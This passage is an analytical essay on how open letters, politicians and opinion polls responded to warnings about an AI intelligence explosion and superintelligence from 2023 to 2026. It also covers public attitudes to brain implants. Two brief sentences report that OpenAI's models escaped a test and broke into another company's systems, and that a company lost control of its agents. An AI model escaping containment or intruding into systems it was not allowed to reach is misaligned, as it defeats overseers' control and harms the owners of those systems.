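| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and eventually more than 30,000 others | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
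| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and many others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
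| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research |

No major company paused after the March 2023 letter, and Musk founded a new AI company the same year. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, replied that the letter spread hype about imaginary minds. They wanted attention on existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

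The May 2023 statement was a single sentence, and its signatories included people building the technology. Their support made the fear harder to dismiss as ignorance, but it also let critics call the warning marketing, since saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. Strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Neither text mentioned an intelligence explosion, so the signatures don't show how many people expected one.

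People who agree on little else signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but the company heads who had signed the May 2023 statement did not. Dean Ball objected that the 2025 statement was too vague to turn into policy. It is hard to see how scientists could agree on the safety of a system that nobody has built, or how a government would recognise a forbidden system before it was finished.

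The charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms is partly a factual claim, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in experiments on more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time, or about research budgets, where funding one problem often leaves less money for another.

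### The employees' letter of July 2026

The fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from staff at AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone.

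By then, the companies had begun to hand much of their research to AI, and a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Journalists now had an event to report as well as a forecast. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment.

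Gold's headline went further than the letter. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down later if necessary, and did not call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction made so many signatures possible and complained that opponents ignored it.

The letter's careful wording also hides large disagreements among its signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that signatories left on the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and worried they might become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that many insiders take rapid acceleration seriously, but they give little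 indication of how likely those insiders think it is.

Executives soon went further than their staff. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills". Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman had a case by that definition, since AI was already helping to build AI. But the definition was weaker, and so easier to apply, than Vinge's, which required the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era, neither of which had happened.

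### September: the Security Council and the "Hoax Buster"

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace between companies, and seeking global cooperation. Altman and Musk supported him. According to *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report in RTL Today, over the next two days stock prices fell, the UN human rights chief demanded urgent action, and a source said that King Charles would host AI companies in Scotland.

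Donald Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and rejected the idea that AI would destroy the world or that robots would march into cities. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump repeated the message by phone the same day to an audience of technology executives.

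Amodei was writing about software that helps to build better software, which is harder to dismiss than marching robots. Trump's more serious argument was that the United States must not lose a race with China. That argument is about policy and has no bearing on whether AI progress will accelerate. If progress does accelerate, the race will matter more, and so will the danger of developing AI carelessly.

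His ally David Sacks instead blamed the warnings on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to Basu. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and competition from open-source AI.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, in a meeting the Associated Press covered in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The council had first discussed AI in July 2023, when Jack Clark was one of the speakers. This time, Altman and Amodei warned about machines that their own companies were trying to build, only weeks after one of those companies had lost control of its agents during a test.

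Five days later, Chan and colleagues published their paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they said self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, and mentioned only later in the article that they considered one far from certain.

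On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord gave companies that had asked for restraint an agreement to cite, and it let Trump oversee AI safety without conceding that he had been wrong about the danger.

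### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

Trump liked the term "super intelligence" much more than the warnings about it. A week before the accord, he again dismissed fears of robots attacking people and promised to press ahead with "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Celebitchy's *Trump is mad that Fox News isn't calling AI 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a news report that he signed an executive order in September titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Officials then began to correct reporters who said "AI".

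On 27 October, Trump announced that he would ban the term "artificial intelligence" from official documents, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026). A month later, he complained that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial" and claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use it. Critics, including several conservatives quoted by RadarOnline, mostly objected that a president should not police language. Hardly anyone in these exchanges asked whether current AI systems were superintelligent.

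By the start of December, the American government had made "super intelligence" its usual name for AI. Bostrom had used the term to warn about machines far beyond human ability, but Trump applies it to any chatbot. How often newspapers print it is therefore now a very poor measure of how many people share Bostrom's concern.

### Warnings from the builders in November

METR's report on Anthropic and the shorter forecasts that followed gave the press more to write about. Fifteen years after Grossman had to ask his readers not to gag at such predictions, the military news site Defense One said in a headline on 19 November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

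Three days later, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would greatly affect humanity's future. He was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which made AI research look easy to him by comparison. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also quotes him saying that this path was "not inevitable". He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company to spend most of its compute on customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

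Politicians used Wang's post to argue for laws they already supported. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that after the post, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to act, while Representative Yassamin Ansari said the matter couldn't wait until 2027. Campaigners had marched in London against extinction by AI the day before Wang's post. The bill had not become law, but only a few years earlier, few politicians would discuss banning superintelligence.

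Others were unimpressed by Wang's warning about a technology he was building himself. The statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang never offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. An anonymous satirist made the same point in the headline *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming. She thought the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

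The charge that AI predictions are marketing is now common enough to appear in celebrity news. The Hollywood Gossip's *Donald Trump Rants & Raves Over Fox News A.I. Coverage* claims that companies use grand names for AI mostly to attract investors. Talk of an imminent singularity may help them find the investors they need, but in September the alarm drove share prices down and strengthened the case for laws that would forbid the companies' most ambitious products. Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. The charge also doesn't apply to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. It is more useful as a reason to judge executives by what their companies do, as Fithian did.

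### Discussion and belief

Much of the coverage shows only that important people are talking about an intelligence explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that 23 of 25 experts thought automating AI research could lead to one. Most of the interviews it described, by Field and colleagues, also included technical doubts about explosive growth, but someone who read only the news item would think the experts were nearly unanimous.

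Reporters have also struggled to establish basic facts. Within days of Wang's post, ETV Bharat reported that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved, Common Dreams called the proof unverified, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* said the problem remained unsolved. It also cautioned that a warning from an executive like Wang does not prove that superintelligence has arrived or must arrive.

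People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements to reporters. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, according to Axios, and senior researchers have changed jobs to work on self-improving AI. They seem to believe in at least the feedback loop, though a small chance of an enormous profit would justify the bet. Governments have done much less. In mid-September, AFP described Congress as deadlocked on AI, and the White House accord has no legal force. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably want something enforceable.

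### The quieter reception of merger

In 2011, merger was the prediction that attracted the most attention and the one people found hardest to accept. Time advertised its cover story with the claim that the moment "when humans and machines merge" was fast approaching. Kurzweil told Grossman that some audiences could accept computers more intelligent than people but balked at big changes to the human lifespan. In *The Future Brain*, a public radio interview from WNYC Studios, Brooke Gladstone stopped him to point out that he had "just breezed by some extraordinary predictions", including downloadable personalities.

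Geraci, the scholar who compared these predictions with religion, argued in *There and Back Again* that popular science and science fiction were making mind uploading seem normal and encouraging people to believe in it. One of his examples was Stross's novel *Accelerando*. Stross later rejected the singularity, which suggests that people can write vividly about an idea, or read about it, without believing it.

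By 2026, merger had almost disappeared from the political debate. The employees who signed the July letter wanted time to strengthen oversight, and did not suggest merging with machines to keep up. Musk still talks about symbiosis with AI, but since Neuralink's first operation in 2024, attention has shifted to its patients. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, played chess on a livestream by moving the cursor with his thoughts. Viewers could see why he wanted the implant, whatever they thought of predictions about 2045. Chinese coverage of the NEO device is similar, with headlines about medical approval and hope for paralysed patients.

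The medical use of implants also changed what critics ask. Regulators want to know whether an implant is safe and whether it helps a particular kind of patient. Journalists ask about loosened threads, animal experiments and who will maintain the device if the company fails. These questions can be answered, which may be why the debate is calmer than the one about immortality. But a reader can approve of an implant for paralysis, and be delighted for Arbaugh, while still thinking Kurzweil's plans to merge humans with AI are nonsense.

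## What opinion polls show

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and in October 2026 a third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. But pollsters rarely ask whether AI will speed up its own development, so we know much more about how many people worry about AI than about how many expect an intelligence explosion. Polls on human-machine merger are fewer and older. In those, most people favoured brain implants for paralysed patients but didn't want implants to make themselves more capable.

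### American opinion in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

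A CBS News survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that people generally wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that the share who saw a "high risk" was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

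People tend to think AI will be worse for society than for themselves. In the same poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative impact on society while 31% expected one on themselves, according to the blog post *Polls* (2026). These views can be consistent, since someone whose own job is safe can still worry about other people's.

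### How many people expect extinction?

Figures from 2026 polls range from about a quarter of Americans to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question. The online magazine The Argument found the lowest figure when it polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The news site POLITICO commissioned a survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results.

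| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| POLITICO | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

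These results don't have to conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call it unlikely, consider the risk high for something so terrible, and say they are concerned. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. He presumably considers that a high risk, though a figure just above 10% would still make survival much more likely. We therefore can't treat the 33% in the ABC poll as a probability of extinction, or say that a third of Americans expect to die because of AI.

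Combining answers can also make fear look stronger. The Express Tribune's headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is accurate, but it combines three answers from the POLITICO poll. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26%, the largest of the three groups, saw only a moderate one.

Even the 17% may be too high. Many online polls use people who volunteer to answer surveys, some of whom click through without reading the questions. In a 2022 experiment by Pew, 12% of such volunteers under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The AP-NORC and ABC polls are less vulnerable because they use panels that NORC and Ipsos recruit by random sampling.

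Two polls from 2023 show how much results may depend on what is asked. In January, Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. That summer, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for tighter control of AI, reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually pose such a threat. People can believe that something could happen without worrying about it, as most do with asteroid strikes, and Monmouth asked about worry while the think tank asked about possibility.

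The 21-point gap may reflect more than wording, because one poll surveyed adults and the other surveyed voters several months later. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and ask each half one of the two questions.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Support for restraint also depends on the choices a poll offers. The two main options in a POLITICO poll were that AI is good enough now, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, and that developers should continue for the sake of significant benefits. In the United States, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. But the first option combines the opinion that AI is good enough with the opinion that developers should pause. Someone who thinks companies are being reckless, but also thinks AI is far from good enough at medicine, has no obvious answer.

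In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 30% of people wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down. Evaluating safety could take a few months or many years, and people may have had either in mind, so the 30% figure may not contradict CBS News' finding that very few people want to stop development.

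A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 55% of respondents thought slowing down AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The remaining third were unsure or didn't answer. That share is large given that other polls seem to get clear answers to the question, and it suggests that many people have no firm opinion until a pollster gives them a list of answers.

In 2025 the Axios Harris 100 Poll asked whether businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, or advance quickly despite possible mistakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% chose getting it right. This doesn't show that 77% want companies to slow down, because almost everyone prefers care to carelessness, and some of them may think companies are already careful enough.

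News reports sometimes misstate what a poll asked. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology should be slowed, but AP-NORC had asked whether AI was developing too fast. Someone could think so and still oppose a slowdown for fear that China would take the lead.

### Opinions about superintelligence

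People who say AI is moving "too fast" may be worried about something other than an intelligence explosion. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, said that once progress gets going "it progresses fast on its own", but that the speed didn't really bother her. Her remark comes close to describing a feedback loop, but she would count as satisfied in a poll about pace.

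Some surveys have asked about AI more intelligent than people. In the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI minds, 63% of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

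The institute was about to publish its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so it had a reason to want a large number. Its 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it after good safety tests. The AIMS result is some evidence that the institute's wording did not create the opposition, but the questions differ enough that the close match may be a coincidence. Neither question shows how soon people expect such AI or whether they think AI would build it.

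### Concern is not the same as priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI. Someone can worry about extinction but put rent and medical bills first, or see no way to affect the outcome by voting, so Jain goes too far in concluding in the title that these voters "don't care". In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, as did 49% in the ABC poll.

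The same figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Voters who made AI a priority therefore seem only slightly more likely to expect extinction than voters overall (about a third compared with 27%), although rounding makes this comparison rough. Many of them may be thinking about jobs, schools or data centres.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An intelligence explosion could lead to either, but people could use AI to harm humanity without one.

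### Opinion outside the United States

POLITICO's September survey also covered Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45.1% and 50.8% of people, depending on the country, wanted to pause AI development, while 30.6% to 39.8% wanted it to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw very little risk or none.

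In every country polled, more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* opens by saying that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but its own figures put support at about half.

Across the six countries, an average of 12% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States. Americans therefore seem more likely than others to choose the most extreme answer, although their support for a pause is typical. Dima (2026) explains in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that concern about the pace mostly crossed party lines in Europe and Canada. All six countries are rich Western democracies, so the survey doesn't measure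 opinion in countries such as China or India.

### How American attitudes have changed

Few poll questions about AI have been asked in the same words for more than a few years, but Monmouth asked about the threat to human existence in both 2015 and 2023. The share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. Most of the increase was among those who were "very worried", who rose from 16% to 25%. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 11-point increase.

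The order of the questions might explain some of it, though. In both years, Monmouth asked about extinction after describing armed drones and AI in nuclear power plants, which could have made respondents more pessimistic. In 2023 it had also just asked about students cheating with ChatGPT and about a federal agency to regulate AI.

Answers to Monmouth's more general question hardly changed. In 2015, 42% said AI would do society more harm than good, and in 2023, 41% did. Another polling company had asked the same question in 1987, when 39% expected more harm. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015, well before chatbots became popular, and then to 9% in 2023.

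Other organisations have repeated their own questions more recently. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. Gallup (2026) reports on its business and society series with Bentley University. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers Quinnipiac's question about daily life.

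| Series | Answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | Worried about a threat to human existence | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (2023), 43% (2025) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

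These series show different trends rather than a steady increase in alarm. In Pew's, concern jumped during 2023 and then stayed about the same. Gallup's results improved until 2025, then became more negative in 2026. Quinnipiac's worsened sharply between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The questions differ, so results can improve in one series while they worsen in another. In the AIMS survey, opposition to creating AI with a mind of its own was also higher in 2023 than in 2021, but that question concerns sentience, not speed.

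None of these series tracks whether people think AI is developing too fast. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%, but its poll covered all adults, not just voters. That could easily account for the five-point difference, so the two polls don't show that concern grew.

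Quinnipiac's results on extinction have a similar problem because the 2023 and 2026 polls asked different questions. In 2023, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The 73% in 2026 comes from a question about concern. People who expected AI to do some of both had to choose in 2023, but in 2026 they could express concern while still hoping for benefits.

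### Party, age and familiarity

In 2023, Republicans seemed slightly more afraid of AI than Democrats. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump voters and 60% of Joe Biden voters worried that AI could threaten humanity's future (i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*). By autumn 2026 the gap had reversed. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

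The parties still agree on more than these figures suggest. In POLITICO's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most Republicans in the ABC poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. CBS News found that opinions didn't closely follow party. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation striking when Americans are so divided on almost everything else.

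Age differences have probably reversed too. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over worried about a threat to human existence, compared with 46% of those under 35. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious generation. But in AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 70% of people under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. ABC found that 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Neither the AP-NORC nor the ABC result is about extinction, so older people may still be more afraid of that.

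Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to make people more or less afraid that it will end humanity. In 2015, the Monmouth University Poll found that 44% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. Worry varied much more with education, from 54% among people with a high-school education or less to 28% among college graduates.

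Using AI doesn't reliably make people optimistic about it either. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to *Polls*, yet only 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society. People may use AI because it is useful, or because employers or teachers expect it, and still dislike what they expect to happen next.

### Why opinion may have shifted

One rise in concern about AI fits the timing of ChatGPT's release. Pew's measure of concern had barely moved by December 2022, just after the release, but was 14 points higher by August 2023. Wider awareness of AI can't explain the increase in worry by itself. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people who told Monmouth they had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 35%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, total worry in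 2023 would have been about 43%, slightly lower than in 2015. People with the same level of familiarity must therefore have become more worried, perhaps because what they were hearing had changed.

The warnings of September 2026 reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the polls show little sign that the warnings turned many people against AI in general. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could be chance in a sample of 1,277. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm in daily life was two points lower than in March. The warnings could still have made people more afraid of extinction in particular, but none of these pollsters asked about extinction in the same words before and after the warnings.

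Most of the recent decline in opinion of AI therefore came earlier, and ordinary concerns may explain it better. Quinnipiac's March poll found growing fears about jobs and education. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% job losses. Two-thirds of people in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres. Gallup found that young adults had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and other things, which could help explain why they are now so negative.

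Trump's dismissal of the dangers may have widened the gap between the parties. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with MAGA approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But the parties already disagreed about regulation in 2023, when 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans told Monmouth they favoured a federal AI agency. As AI became a political issue, people may have adjusted their opinion of the danger to match their party's position on regulation. These polls can't separate that effect from the effect of Trump's posts, because they didn't follow the same people over time.

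### Attitudes to merging with machines

The best surveys on human enhancement come from Pew, and they predate both ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant. In March 2016 Pew asked 4,726 American adults about brain chips that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. Sixty-nine percent were very or somewhat worried about the idea and 34% were enthusiastic, though people could be both. About a third said they would want such an implant themselves, and two-thirds said they would not.

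Pew surveyed 10,260 adults on the subject again in November 2021 and published the results in 2022. Fifty-six percent said widespread use of brain chips to process information faster and more accurately would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and the rest weren't sure. Twenty percent would want a chip themselves, and 78% would not. Willingness seems to have fallen since 2016, but Pew described the technology differently in the two surveys, so the results aren't directly comparable.

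People were much more positive about medical uses. In the 2021 survey, 77% favoured implants that would let paralysed people move more, and 64% favoured them for treating age-related mental decline.

| Use of a brain chip (Pew, 2021) | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Restoring movement to paralysed people | 77% |
| Treating age-related mental decline | 64% |
| Processing information faster, as a good idea for society | 13% |
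| Processing information faster, for oneself | 20% |

The last two rows come from different questions, and the 13% would have been higher without a "not sure" option. But the gap is too large for wording alone to explain. Treating mental decline is a middle case, since it would restore an ability that many healthy people lose as they age. If such treatments worked well, people might gradually accept stronger ones, and the line between treatment and enhancement would become harder to draw.

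The newer AIMS survey found majority support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. But "hybrid" may make people think of a film monster more than a patient moving a cursor with a brain implant, so people who support the ban might still approve of Neuralink's medical trial.

Few respondents had seen an implant in use. People who reject a hypothetical operation may change their minds if friends have it safely or if colleagues with implants are promoted first. They may also become more opposed if implants fail or companies abandon their patients. The surveys are therefore good evidence that Kurzweil's and Musk's plans had little public appeal in 2016 and 2021, but they don't reliably predict what people would do if the technology worked.
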